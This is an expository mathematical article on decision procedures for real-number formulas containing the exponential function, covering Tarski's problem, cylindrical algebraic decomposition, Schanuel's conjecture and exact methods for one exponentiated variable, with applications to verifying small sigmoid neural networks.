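# Exact decision procedures for formulas with the exponential function, and how far they reach on small sigmoid networks

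## What is to be decided, and why does the exponential function make it hard?

A decision procedure is an algorithm that takes any statement of a fixed kind and, after finitely many steps, correctly returns true or false. Alfred Tarski found one in 1930 for a class of statements about the real numbers. These statements combine comparisons between polynomials with rational coefficients using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", where the last two range over the reals. If the statements may also contain the exponential function e^x, no known algorithm provably handles every case.

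In *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, a reprint of his 1948 monograph, Tarski (1998) defines a decision method for a class of sentences as a method that always settles in a finite number of steps whether a given sentence belongs to the class. A program that answers most questions but runs forever on the rest does not meet this definition.

Statements with e^x come up in neural network verification, where the goal is to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every allowed input.

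### A network property as a formula

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, the activation function. A common choice is the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = e^x/(e^x + 1),

which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 1/2 at x = 0. Take a network with one input, two sigmoid neurons and the output N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x), and suppose its designer wants the output never to exceed 3/5 for inputs between 0 and 1. The property fails exactly when

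there exist x, y, z with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y(1 + e^x) = e^x, z(1 + e^(2x)) = e^(2x) and 2y − z > 3/5.

The two equations force y to equal σ(x) and z to equal σ(2x). Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, encodes sigmoid neurons this way and states more useful properties in the same style. One is robustness, which requires that a small change to an image not change the label the network gives it. Another is fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender get the same decision.

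*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a verification query as the question of whether some input and its output together satisfy a given condition, usually a description of what must not happen. Its toy network has three inputs and two neurons with the activation function max(0, z). The difference of those two neurons' values goes into a sigmoid neuron, and the network multiplies the result by 4. The query is whether inputs between 0 and 1 can produce an output in [0, 0.25] or [0.5, 0.75]. Rough arithmetic is enough to show that they cannot, because the sigmoid neuron never receives anything below −1, so the output is at least 4σ(−1), about 1.08. A decision procedure must also handle queries where the margin is tiny or zero.

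### Polynomial arithmetic and its decision procedure

Polynomial arithmetic over the reals consists of all statements of the kind described at the start that do not use e^x. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. He found the method in 1930 and published it in 1948, according to Collins's *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*.

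The method works by quantifier elimination, which means rewriting a formula with "for all" or "there exists" as an equivalent one without them. For example, "there exists x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. If a statement has no free variables, elimination leaves only comparisons between rational numbers, such as 0 < 3. These are easy to check, so a method for eliminating quantifiers is also a decision method.

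Tarski's algorithm took too much computation to be practical. In 1975 Collins proposed cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides space into finitely many cells on which each given polynomial has constant sign. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) runs the first of CAD's three phases on a circle, x² + y² − 1 = 0, and a curve with a cusp, x³ − y² = 0, an example small enough to finish by hand.

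The projection phase removes y. It collects the coefficients of the polynomials, their discriminants (zero where two roots in y merge) and the resultants of pairs (zero where two polynomials share a root), as *Quantifier Elimination Meets Treewidth* (2026) describes. The circle's discriminant is zero at x = −1 and x = 1, and the cusp curve's is zero at x = 0. The resultant of the two is zero where x³ + x² − 1 = 0, which has one real root, near 0.755.

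In the base phase, the algorithm isolates these four roots by computing disjoint intervals that contain one root each. The roots divide the x-axis into four points and five open intervals, and the algorithm picks a sample from every piece. It picks a rational number from each open interval, and it describes each root exactly by a polynomial and an interval that contains that root but no other root of the polynomial.

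In the lifting step, the algorithm substitutes each sample for x, which leaves polynomials in y alone, then isolates their roots and cuts the vertical line there. Over x = 1/2 there are four roots and hence nine pieces, and the whole plane has 51 cells. Each polynomial has constant sign on a cell, so one sample point per cell is enough. Checking at most 51 points is therefore enough to decide whether any point inside the circle satisfies y² < x³. The point (1/2, 0) does, so the answer is yes.

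The computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables. According to *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* (2025), the number of cells may be doubly exponential in the number of variables, partly because of projection. Projection pairs up the polynomials, so m polynomials produce roughly m² new ones, and the next round squares that number again. Ten polynomials in five variables need four rounds, which produce about 10^16 polynomials. The degrees grow too, but for a fixed number of variables the computation is only polynomial in the degree, according to *Exact Evaluation of Probabilistic Programs with Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2026).

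Network queries are easier to decide because they need only "there exists". For a statement with a single block of n such quantifiers and m comparisons of degree at most d, a later algorithm by Basu, Pollack and Roy runs in time roughly (md + 1)^O(n), which is singly exponential in n, according to the bounds quoted in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* by Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti.

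### What breaks when e^x comes in

Tarski asked whether his result extends to statements that also contain e^x, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks with the sigmoid and a few related activation functions is equivalent to this problem.

Quantifier elimination no longer works once formulas contain e^x. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, trace the counterexample to Osgood. Wilkie published a weaker result in 1996, showing that every formula with e^x is equivalent to one that has only "there exists" quantifiers, all at the front. This removes alternations of "for all" and "there exists", but the remaining quantifiers cannot always be eliminated. The remaining task is to decide whether equations in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials have a real solution.

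A more elementary obstacle turns up even in the two-neuron network. N(x) increases on the interval from 0 to 1, so the designer's property holds if and only if N(1) ≤ 3/5. Clearing denominators, this comes down to the sign of the constant

2e³ − 8e² + 7e − 3.

A calculator gives about −2.91, so the property holds. If it had shown 0.000000 instead, more digits might reveal a tiny positive or negative number, which would settle the question. But if the constant were exactly zero, every further approximation would be another small interval around zero, and a program that runs until it finds the sign would never stop. Computing digits can therefore show that a constant is nonzero, but not that it is zero.

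This zero-test problem has no general solution. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti point out that finding the sign of a polynomial is undecidable at numbers given only by a program that computes their digits. They also explain that the test becomes possible when there is a known gap around zero. Suppose a constant c is known to be either zero or larger than 1/t in absolute value, for some t that one can compute. It is then enough to approximate c with an error below 1/(2t). If the approximation is at most 1/(2t) in absolute value, c is zero; otherwise c has the sign of the approximation.

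For algebraic numbers, which are the roots of non-zero polynomials with integer coefficients, such gaps follow from the degrees of the polynomials and the sizes of their coefficients. This is why CAD can calculate with a sample point like the root near 0.755 and always finish. For numbers that involve exponentials, we have to look to number theory for such gaps.

### What number theory settles

Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that e^a is transcendental, meaning not algebraic, for every non-zero algebraic number a. Taking a = 1, e is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients, so the constant above for the two-neuron network cannot be zero. More generally, let P be a polynomial in two variables with integer coefficients, and let a be a non-zero algebraic number. Then P(a, e^a) can be zero only if P(a, Y) is the zero polynomial in Y, which one can test exactly because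 its coefficients are algebraic numbers. If P(a, Y) is not the zero polynomial, computing enough digits of P(a, e^a) will determine its sign, but Lindemann's theorem gives no estimate of how many digits that takes.

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass extended the result to several exponents at once. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only when every multiplier is zero. They are algebraically independent if no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, if algebraic numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent. For example, e and e^√2 are algebraically independent because 1 and √2 are linearly independent over the rationals.

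Both theorems require algebraic exponents, and two sigmoid neurons in sequence are enough to break this condition. When the second neuron receives σ(1) as its input, its output contains e^σ(1), whose exponent σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is transcendental. Lindemann's theorem therefore does not apply to a polynomial in e and e^σ(1).

Stephen Schanuel's conjecture, first published in 1966, would fill this gap. It says that if the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent. When all the zᵢ are algebraic, the n independent numbers must be the exponentials, which is the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. In the two-layer example, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = σ(1), so at least two of the numbers 1, σ(1), e and e^(σ(1)) would be algebraically independent. Since 1 is rational and σ(1) is a rational function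 of e, those two would have to include e^(σ(1)), and e and e^(σ(1)) would be algebraically independent. No non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients would then vanish at this pair, so computing enough digits would always determine the polynomial's sign there.

The conjecture is still unproved. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and Their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, called it a famous open problem in October, and D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, took it as a hypothesis in November. Much weaker claims are open too. The conjecture, applied to 1 and iπ, implies that e and π are algebraically independent, yet *Tail Criteria, No-Go Audits, and Apéry-Type Certificate Obstructions* (2026) treats even the irrationality of e + π as unsolved. We can prove that e + π and eπ are not both algebraic, because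 e and π are the roots of X² − (e + π)X + eπ, and if both coefficients were algebraic, e and π would be too, but they are transcendental.

### Decidable, if the conjecture holds

In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, then an algorithm decides every statement built from polynomials and e^x. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm stops. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) notes that whenever the algorithm stops, its answer is correct without any assumption. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that such an algorithm exists if and only if a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture holds, so a full solution of Tarski's problem requires some transcendental number theory.

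Berarducci and Gallinaro's new proof clearly separates correctness from termination. They start from axioms that are true of the real numbers. In essence, these describe an ordered field in which every bounded set that a formula can define has a least upper bound, with a function exp that equals its own derivative and takes the value 1 at 0. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, every statement with e^x can be proved or refuted from these axioms. A program can therefore decide a statement by listing all proofs until it finds one that proves or refutes it. Any answer it finds is correct because the axioms are true. Without the conjecture, the program might search forever, and even with it, the argument gives no useful limit on the length of the search.

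Macintyre and Wilkie's original argument ultimately requires computing a gap around zero. Given n equations in n variables and their exponentials, and a further expression g of the same kind, one must find a number t such that at every non-singular solution (roughly, one where the equations cross cleanly), g is either zero or larger than 1/t in absolute value. Such a t exists by a theorem of Askold Khovanskii, but nobody has an unconditional method for computing it.

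### Asking for less

Researchers have used the conditional result as a black box for questions about dynamical systems, stochastic games, differential privacy and neural networks. *Verisig* (2018), for instance, derives from it that one can decide which outputs a sigmoid network can reach, provided Schanuel's conjecture holds. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti observe that some of these questions do not need every statement with e^x, and they removed the conjecture from one proof about stochastic games. There are several ways to restrict the problem:

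- Exponentiate only one variable, and let the others occur in polynomials. Lindemann's theorem then does most of the work, and some procedures of this type need no conjecture.
- Keep a single variable but nest exp and log to any depth. Constants such as e^e come back, and with them zero tests that no known theorem covers.
- Fix the base and allow only its integer powers, so that a formula may contain "x is a power of 2" but not e^x for arbitrary x. This is decidable for many bases, e and π among them.
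- Assume an oracle, a subroutine that supplies signs without any algorithm behind it. Much of the work on Pfaffian functions, a wide class that includes e^x, proceeds this way.
- Replace e^x by polynomials or fractions of polynomials that lie just above or below it, and hand the result to a procedure for polynomial arithmetic. The theorem prover MetiTarski does this. It can prove many inequalities, but a failed attempt leaves the question open.

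## How is a formula decided when only one variable is exponentiated?

Lindemann's theorem settles whether P(a, e^a) is zero for any algebraic number a. This is enough for a complete decision procedure when only one variable is exponentiated. *Deciding polynomial-exponential problems* (Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning, 2008) presents such a procedure, which depends on no unproved conjecture.

Polynomial methods first remove every variable except the exponentiated one, x. The procedure then isolates the real zeros of the expressions in x and e^x that remain, and tests the formula at each zero and at one point in each gap between zeros. We can follow it on the sentence

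there are x and z with z ≠ 0 and z² = 3x − e^x.

### The sentences it accepts

The input must be prenex, meaning that all its quantifiers come first, followed by a combination of polynomial comparisons with integer coefficients. Only the variable bound by the first (outermost) quantifier may occur in the exponential function.

The exponentiated variable is called bare if it also occurs outside the exponential, as x does in 3x − e^x. Bare variables cause all the difficulty, because if x occurred only inside e^x, we could replace e^x with y, add the condition y > 0 and decide the resulting sentence with a procedure for polynomial arithmetic.

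Some sentences belong to this class even though they don't appear to at first. Neighbouring "there exists" quantifiers can be swapped, so the exponentiated variable need not be written first. Powers such as e^(2x) are allowed because they are powers of e^x, and multiplying by e^x clears e^(−x). *Deciding Linear-Trigonometric Problems* (Anai and Weispfenning, 2001) uses a trick for sine and cosine that also works for exponentials. Here it turns "there are u and v with uv = e^(u − 2v)" into the equivalent "there are x, u and v with x = u − 2v and uv = e^x", which exponentiates only x. The query about the two-neuron network N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x) qualifies too, since both neurons exponentiate multiples of the same input.

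The sentence "For every z > 0 there is an x with e^x = z" does not qualify, because the exponentiated variable, x, is the inner one. A sentence about e^x + e^z does not qualify either if x and z also occur outside the exponentials.

### Removing the other variables

The procedure treats e^x as a fresh variable y. In the example, the part after "there is an x" becomes "there is a z with z ≠ 0 and z² = 3x − y", which belongs to polynomial arithmetic. The square of a non-zero real number is positive, and every positive number has a square root, so this part is equivalent to 3x − y > 0. The equivalence holds for all real x and y, and therefore also when y = e^x. What remains to be decided is

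there is an x with 3x − e^x > 0.

For longer formulas, a quantifier elimination method such as CAD does this. If the outermost quantifier is "for all", the procedure decides the negation and reverses the answer.

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti write the remaining problem as "there are x and y with y = e^x and φ(x, y)", where φ is a formula of polynomial arithmetic. φ describes a region of the plane whose boundaries are algebraic curves, and the problem is to decide whether the graph of e^x meets that region. In the example, the region is everything below the line y = 3x.

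This is also why x has to be the outermost quantified variable. If a sentence began "for every w there is an x", the boundary curves would depend on w, and the procedure would have to eliminate x from a formula containing e^x for all values of w at once. Quantifier elimination of that kind is impossible in general.

### Finding the zeros of P(x, e^x)

The formula φ contains finitely many polynomials P(x, y). The truth value of φ(x, e^x) can change only where one of the functions P(x, e^x) is zero, so the procedure has to isolate those zeros.

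The procedure relies on Rolle's theorem, which says that the derivative f′ of a differentiable function f has a zero between any two zeros of f. The zeros of f′ divide the line into intervals on which f only rises or only falls. Each interval contains at most one zero of f, and it contains one exactly when f has opposite signs near its two ends. Isolating the zeros of f therefore reduces to isolating those of f′, then those of f″, and so on.

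For a polynomial this recursion ends because the degree falls at every step. For e^x it would never end, since e^x is its own derivative. The procedure therefore uses pseudo-derivatives, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isolating Bounded and Unbounded Real Roots of a Mixed Trigonometric-Polynomial*, explain in their summary of it. The idea is to differentiate and then remove a factor that is never zero. To see why this helps, write

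f(x) = a₀(x) + a₁(x)e^x + … + aₘ(x)e^(mx),

where the coefficients are polynomials. The derivative of aₖ(x)e^(kx) is (aₖ′(x) + k·aₖ(x))e^(kx). Differentiation therefore lowers the degree of a₀ and leaves the degrees of the other coefficients unchanged. After enough rounds a₀ has disappeared and every remaining term contains e^x. Dividing by e^x does not move any zeros, because e^x is always positive, and it lowers the highest power of e^x by one. The polynomial that used to multiply e^x now stands alone, and differentiation can remove it in turn.

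For example, the derivative of e^(2x) − 4xe^x + 1 is 2e^x(e^x − 2x − 2), and we can drop the factor 2e^x. Differentiating e^x − 2x − 2 gives e^x − 2, and differentiating again gives e^x, which we divide by e^x to get 1. A nonzero constant has no zeros, so the recursion stops there and returns through the earlier functions in reverse order.

The same argument limits how many zeros there can be. *Some examples of kinetic scheme whose diffusion limit is Il'in's exponential-fitting* (2017) uses it to prove an estimate due to Pólya and Szegő: if the coefficients a₀, …, aₘ have degrees k₀, …, kₘ, then f has at most

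(k₀ + 1) + … + (kₘ + 1) − 1

real zeros. Each differentiation loses at most one zero, by Rolle's theorem, and the sum counts the differentiations. For 3x − e^x the bound is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. A similar recursion works for ordinary polynomials of high degree with few terms, where one divides by powers of x instead of e^x. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Computing Real Roots of Sparse Polynomials* (2014) isolates their positive roots from those of the derivative in this way.

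For f(x) = 3x − e^x, the chain of pseudo-derivatives is 3x − e^x, then 3 − e^x, then −1. Since −1 is negative, 3 − e^x is strictly decreasing. It is positive at x = 1 and negative at x = 2, so it has exactly one zero, which lies between 1 and 2. The zero is ln 3, about 1.099, but the procedure needs only the interval.

So f increases up to ln 3 and decreases after it. The term 3x makes f negative far to the left, and −e^x makes it negative far to the right. (In general, the highest power of e^x determines the sign on the far right, and the lowest power determines it on the far left.) Therefore f has no zeros if it is negative at ln 3 and two if it is positive there.

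The exact value of f(ln 3) is 3 ln 3 − 3, about 0.296, but the procedure can find the sign without such a formula. For x between 1 and 2, f(x) lies between 3·1 − e² ≈ −4.4 and 3·2 − e ≈ 3.3. These bounds allow either sign, so the procedure halves the interval, keeps the half in which 3 − e^x changes sign, and computes the bounds again. After four halvings the interval runs from 1.0625 to 1.125, and f is at least 3·1.0625 − e^1.125 ≈ 0.107 everywhere on it. Hence f is positive at ln 3 and has two zeros, near 0.619 and 1.512.

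### Why the computation stops

If f(ln 3) were exactly zero, the halving would go on forever. The curve y = e^x would then touch the line y = 3x without crossing it, and f would have a double zero. The procedure must be able to rule this out or detect it.

Let F and G be coprime polynomials in x and y with integer coefficients, meaning that they have no non-constant factor in common. Suppose that F(x, e^x) and G(x, e^x) are both zero at some number a. The resultant of F and G that removes y is a non-zero polynomial in x with integer coefficients, and it is zero wherever F and G are both zero, so a is algebraic. The same argument, using the resultant that removes x, shows that e^a is algebraic. By Lindemann's theorem, a and e^a can both be algebraic only if a = 0.

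The curves F = 0 and G = 0 cross at finitely many points, all with algebraic coordinates. The only point on the graph of e^x with two algebraic coordinates is (0, 1), so the graph can pass through a crossing only there.

In the example, the two polynomials are 3x − y and 3 − y. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3x − 3, so a common zero would need x = 1 and e = 3, which is impossible because e is transcendental. We therefore know without computing any digits that f(ln 3) is not zero, so the halving must succeed.

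Chen and Ge (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, prove a version for several exponentials e^(v₁x), …, e^(vₙx), whose exponents v₁, …, vₙ are algebraic and linearly independent over the rationals. They want to know whether a system governed by linear differential equations can enter an unsafe state, and the solutions of such equations contain exponentials of this type. The argument for a single exponential needs only Lindemann's theorem, but with two or more, the resultant removes only one unknown. The remaining equation still relates x to the other exponentials, so it does not force x to be algebraic, and Chen and Ge have to assume Schanuel's conjecture. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Model Checking Quantum Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, assume it for the same reason.

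The proof gives an exact zero test. Suppose we want the sign of F(x, e^x) at a zero a of some G(x, e^x). We factor G and find an irreducible factor that is zero at a. If this factor divides F, then F is exactly zero there. If it does not, the two are coprime, and F is non-zero unless a = 0. We check that case by substituting x = 0 and e^x = 1, which leaves only integer arithmetic. Whenever F is non-zero, computing it to enough digits gives its sign. The test also lets the procedure order the zeros of different polynomials, since it can shrink the intervals around distinct zeros until they no longer overlap.

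Chen and Ge use the same reasoning to show that if F is irreducible, the function f(x) = F(x, e^x) has no multiple zeros except perhaps at 0. The derivative f′ comes from a polynomial whose degrees in x and y are no higher than those of F. If F divided this polynomial, the quotient would be a constant c, and f′ = cf would make f a multiple of e^(cx), which has no zeros. Otherwise the two polynomials are coprime, so f and f′ can both be zero only at 0.

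Some well-known inequalities involve a double zero at 0. For example, e^x − 1 − x and its derivative e^x − 1 are both zero at x = 0. Computing digits would never settle whether the function's value there is exactly zero. The exact procedure substitutes x = 0 and y = e^0 = 1, obtains 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and determines that the function decreases before this point and increases after it. This proves that e^x ≥ 1 + x for all x.

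The procedure is guaranteed to stop, but not to stop quickly. The 3 in the example can be replaced by 2.718281828, because multiplying by 10⁹ makes the coefficients integers. The line y = cx is tangent to the graph of e^x when c = e, and this c is slightly smaller, so the line lies just below the graph. The largest value of cx − e^x is about −4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the sentence false, but the procedure needs roughly ten decimal places to establish this. Using more digits of e in the coefficient would bring the maximum even closer to zero.

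### Testing the formula

The two zeros of 3x − e^x divide the real line into three intervals, so five test points are enough, for instance 0, the zero near 0.619, 1, the zero near 1.512, and 2. At x = 1 the value is 3 − e ≈ 0.28, which is positive, so the sentence is true. One solution is x = 1 and z = √(3 − e) ≈ 0.53.

Here the answer came from a gap, but a formula with an equation may be true only at the zeros. For example, to decide "there is an x with 3x = e^x and 5x < 3", the procedure has to find the sign of 5x − 3 at both zeros of 3x − e^x. The sign cannot be zero because 5x − 3 and 3x − y are coprime. Computing the zeros to two or three decimals, about 0.619 and 1.512, shows that 5x − 3 is positive at both, so the sentence is false.

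Rational test points can be used in the gaps because Chen and Ge prove that P(q, e^q) is never zero for a rational q ≠ 0, unless the coefficients of the powers of e^x have a common factor. If they do, as in (2x − 1)(3x − e^x), one factors it out and isolates its roots as those of an ordinary polynomial.

### Logarithms, arctangents and related functions

Very little of this is specific to e^x. In *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems*, McCallum and Weispfenning (2006) had already described an approach for mixed polynomial and transcendental functions, which they called cylindrical analytic decomposition because it follows the pattern of CAD. Their journal article of the same name (2012) covers the natural logarithm and the arctangent as well as the exponential function. A sentence may use only one of these functions, and again only the outermost variable may appear inside that function.

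The zero test also works for any function f that Anai and Weispfenning call strongly transcendental with exceptional point p, meaning that z and f(z) are never both algebraic for z ≠ p. By Lindemann's theorem, e^x has this property with p = 0. The logarithm has it with p = 1, because its graph is the graph of e^x with the axes exchanged.

The cosine requires one more step. If cos x is algebraic, then so is sin x, because cos²x + sin²x = 1. Then e^(ix) = cos x + i·sin x is algebraic too, and by Lindemann's theorem ix is transcendental or zero. So the cosine is strongly transcendental with exceptional point 0. Anai and Weispfenning derive the same property for the sine, the tangent and the inverse functions.

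The recursion has to change slightly when ln x replaces e^x. Differentiating aₖ(x)(ln x)^k gives aₖ′(x)(ln x)^k plus a term with a lower power of ln x, so repeated differentiation removes the coefficient of the highest power first, whereas with e^x it removes the term without an exponential. For example, x ln x becomes ln x + 1 and then 1/x. The logarithm introduces denominators that are powers of x, and the arctangent introduces powers of 1 + x². This fits the account by Chen and colleagues, in which the coefficients are fractions whose denominators are powers of one fixed polynomial. These denominators are never zero on the function's domain, so one can multiply them away.

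McCallum and Weispfenning also show how to translate sentences with many other functions, among them hyperbolic functions, Gaussian functions, and sine and cosine on a bounded interval. It is easy to see how such translations can work:

- The hyperbolic cosine is (e^x + e^(−x))/2, which needs nothing new.
- For the Gaussian function e^(−x²), introduce a variable t with t = −x² and put it first. Only t is then exponentiated, and x becomes an ordinary polynomial variable.
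- For sin x with x between −π and π, let t = tan(x/2). Then x = 2 arctan t and sin x = 2t/(1 + t²), which leaves a formula in t and arctan t.

The sine on the whole real line, however, is zero exactly at the integer multiples of π, so formulas with the sine and π can define the integers. Anai and Weispfenning point out that statements with polynomials, the sine and π can therefore express Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether a polynomial equation has integer solutions. No algorithm can decide that problem, so none can decide all such statements.

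The problem is easier with a single variable. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that locates all real roots of f(x, sin x, cos x), even if there are infinitely many, and it doesn't assume any conjecture. *Reduction of Transcendental Decision Problems over the Reals* (Chen and Xia, 2024) also allows other functions alongside sine and cosine, if they have finitely many zeros and an algorithm can locate them. It shows that such a formula holds for every real x exactly when it holds on a certain bounded interval whose endpoints can be computed.

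Chen and Xia's motivating example is a weight on a spring under water and a bomb thrown from below. Whether the two collide depends on an equation in the time t, e^(−t) and trigonometric functions of 3t. The equation has only one variable, but it is outside McCallum and Weispfenning's class because it combines the exponential function with sine and cosine. Chen and Xia cite a 2016 result of Macintyre that covers such combinations on bounded intervals but depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

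### Earlier procedures for linear formulas

The idea of combining elimination with Lindemann's theorem predates the 2008 procedure. *Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems* (Weispfenning, 2000) gave a decision procedure for formulas in which the other variables occur only linearly. The formulas may contain the exponential of a polynomial, hyperbolic functions and their inverses, and the arctangent. For existential sentences, the procedure can supply a sample solution.

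Anai and Weispfenning's procedure for sine, cosine and tangent shows how this works in the linear case. It first eliminates the other variables, which leaves comparisons between, for example, cos x and straight lines cx + d. A line with non-zero slope lies outside the strip between −1 and 1 once |x| is large enough, so the procedure only needs to check a bounded interval from −s to s. It tests the formula at −s, at each solution of cos x = cx + d or cx + d = 0, and at a point just to the right of each solution.

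The procedure must put the solutions of cos x = cx + d in order, even though they have no standard notation. It does this by finding where the lines y = cx + d cross each other. Two lines with algebraic coefficients cross at a point (α, β) with algebraic coordinates. Since the cosine is strongly transcendental, this point cannot lie on the cosine curve unless α = 0. If α ≠ 0, the point lies above or below the curve, and this determines which line meets the curve first. The later procedure for polynomials uses the same argument with algebraic curves in place of lines.

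The linear procedures cannot handle the example z² = 3x − e^x because z is squared. However, they allow some variables to range over the integers. A procedure for arbitrary polynomials cannot allow this, since it would then have to solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

Anai and Weispfenning also observe that a sentence can be true over the real numbers and false over the real algebraic numbers. The same happens with e^x, since the equation 3x = e^x has two real solutions and, by Lindemann's theorem, neither is algebraic. Polynomial sentences have the same truth value over both, and CAD can describe every sample point by algebraic numbers. With e^x in the formula, some sample points need another description.

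### Quantifier elimination and the implementation in Redlog

*Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2015) gives a decision procedure for formulas in which only the first variable may appear in the exponential function. If a formula has free variables, the procedure returns an equivalent quantifier-free formula instead of true or false. It has four phases: projection, isolation of zeros, lifting, and construction of the final formula. The first three correspond to the phases of CAD.

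The method describes each sample point by a triangular system, in which each equation introduces one more coordinate. For example, to lift the surface z² = 3x − e^x over the point x = ln 3, it uses two equations. The first, e^x − 3 = 0, determines x. The second, z² − 3x + 3 = 0, determines z up to sign, as about ±0.544. Neither coordinate is algebraic, but the two equations and a small interval for each coordinate identify the point exactly.

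Xu, Li and Yang project only along the variables of the input, which avoids the extra work of replacing e^x with a free variable y. With that replacement, polynomial elimination has to work out the answer for every pair (x, y) in the plane, although only the pairs on the curve y = e^x matter. It also adds a variable, and the number of variables is what makes CAD slow. Chen and colleagues report that Xu, Li and Yang isolate the zeros with a modified version of the 2008 algorithm.

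Achatz and colleagues implemented their procedure in Redlog (REDUCE Logic System), a computer logic system. Redlog suits the purpose because it already has quantifier elimination for nonlinear real arithmetic, described in Redlog's *Computing with Logic*, which the first stage requires. The implementation covers only the exponential function, not the logarithm or the arctangent. Chen and colleagues mention a belief that its root isolation is more efficient than that of an earlier algorithm, but give no supporting timings.

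There is no theoretical estimate of the running time. The procedures of 2012 and 2015 find zeros by repeatedly halving intervals. *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2019) notes that nobody had analysed their complexity and that doing so seems difficult. In November 2026, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti still knew of no bound for the 2012 procedure.

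## Can the cost of the one-variable case be bounded?

In *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*, María Laura Barbagallo, Gabriela Jeronimo and Juan Sabia found a bound for the one-variable case with a method that evaluates functions only at algebraic numbers. The method avoids the step that makes bisection hard to analyse, which is finding the sign of one exponential polynomial at a zero of another, such as the sign of 3x − e^x at ln 3. There is no known limit on how many halvings that step takes. The degrees of the polynomials in the formula limit how many evaluations the method needs, and for e^x, results from number theory also bound how much computation each one takes.

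### The functions it covers

The method works with a fixed function φ of one variable that satisfies

φ′(x) = Φ(x, φ(x)),

where Φ(X, Y) is a polynomial with integer coefficients in which Y occurs. Such a φ is a Pfaffian function of order one, which means that its chain has a single member. The formulas may compare any expression F(x, φ(x)) with zero, where F is again a polynomial with integer coefficients.

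For e^x, Φ is Y. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ − σ², so its Φ is Y − Y². For e^(h(x)) with a polynomial h, Φ is h′(X)Y. The logarithm, which McCallum and Weispfenning's procedure covers, is not in the class because its derivative 1/x is not a polynomial in x and ln x.

The differential equation ensures that derivatives stay in the class. For example, the derivative of xσ(x) is σ(x) + x(σ(x) − σ(x)²), which is again a polynomial in x and σ(x).

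### Counting zeros without locating them

For polynomials, Sturm's theorem counts the real roots in an interval without finding them. It uses a list of polynomials that starts with f and f′. Each later entry is the negative of the remainder from dividing the entry two places before it by the entry just before it. The number of distinct roots in the interval is the number of sign changes along the list at the left endpoint minus the number at the right endpoint, provided neither endpoint is a root. Barbagallo (2019), in *Métodos simbólicos para sistemas de ecuaciones e inecuaciones pfaffianas sobre R*, mentions earlier uses of Sturm sequences, first for functions of the form p(x) + q(x)e^(r(x)) and later for F(x, e^x).

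The earlier example, f(x) = 3x − e^x, has derivative 3 − e^x. If we write y for e^x and divide 3 − y by 3x − y as polynomials in y, the remainder is 3 − 3x. The derivative therefore equals 3 − 3x wherever f is zero, and f and 3 − 3x are enough for a Sturm sequence. Since 3 − 3x is zero at x = 1, we cut the line there and treat the two halves separately.

| | far left | just left of 1 | just right of 1 | far right |
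|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − e^x | − | + | + | − |
| 3 − 3x | + | + | − | − |
| sign changes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The number of sign changes drops by one from left to right across each half, so f has one zero on each side of 1. We had to find the sign of only one constant, f(1) = 3 − e.

Dividing polynomials in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x generally produces fractions, so the method uses subresultants, which are polynomials built from determinants of the coefficients. They agree with the remainders up to a factor that depends only on x, and the size of the determinants limits their degrees and coefficients. The line has to be cut at algebraic numbers that are roots of polynomials in x alone, namely the leading coefficients of the subresultants and some related determinants. The method counts any zero of f at a cut point separately.

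### Tarski queries and sign patterns

To decide a formula, we need the signs of other functions at the zeros of f. A Tarski query for f and g gives the number of zeros of f where g is positive minus the number where g is negative. The method computes it the same way it counts zeros, but starts the sequence with f and f′g instead of f and f′. As x moves to the right past a zero of f, the number of sign changes in the sequence falls by one if g is positive there and rises by one if g is negative. A zero of a function in the middle of the sequence does not change this number, since the functions before and after it have opposite signs at that point.

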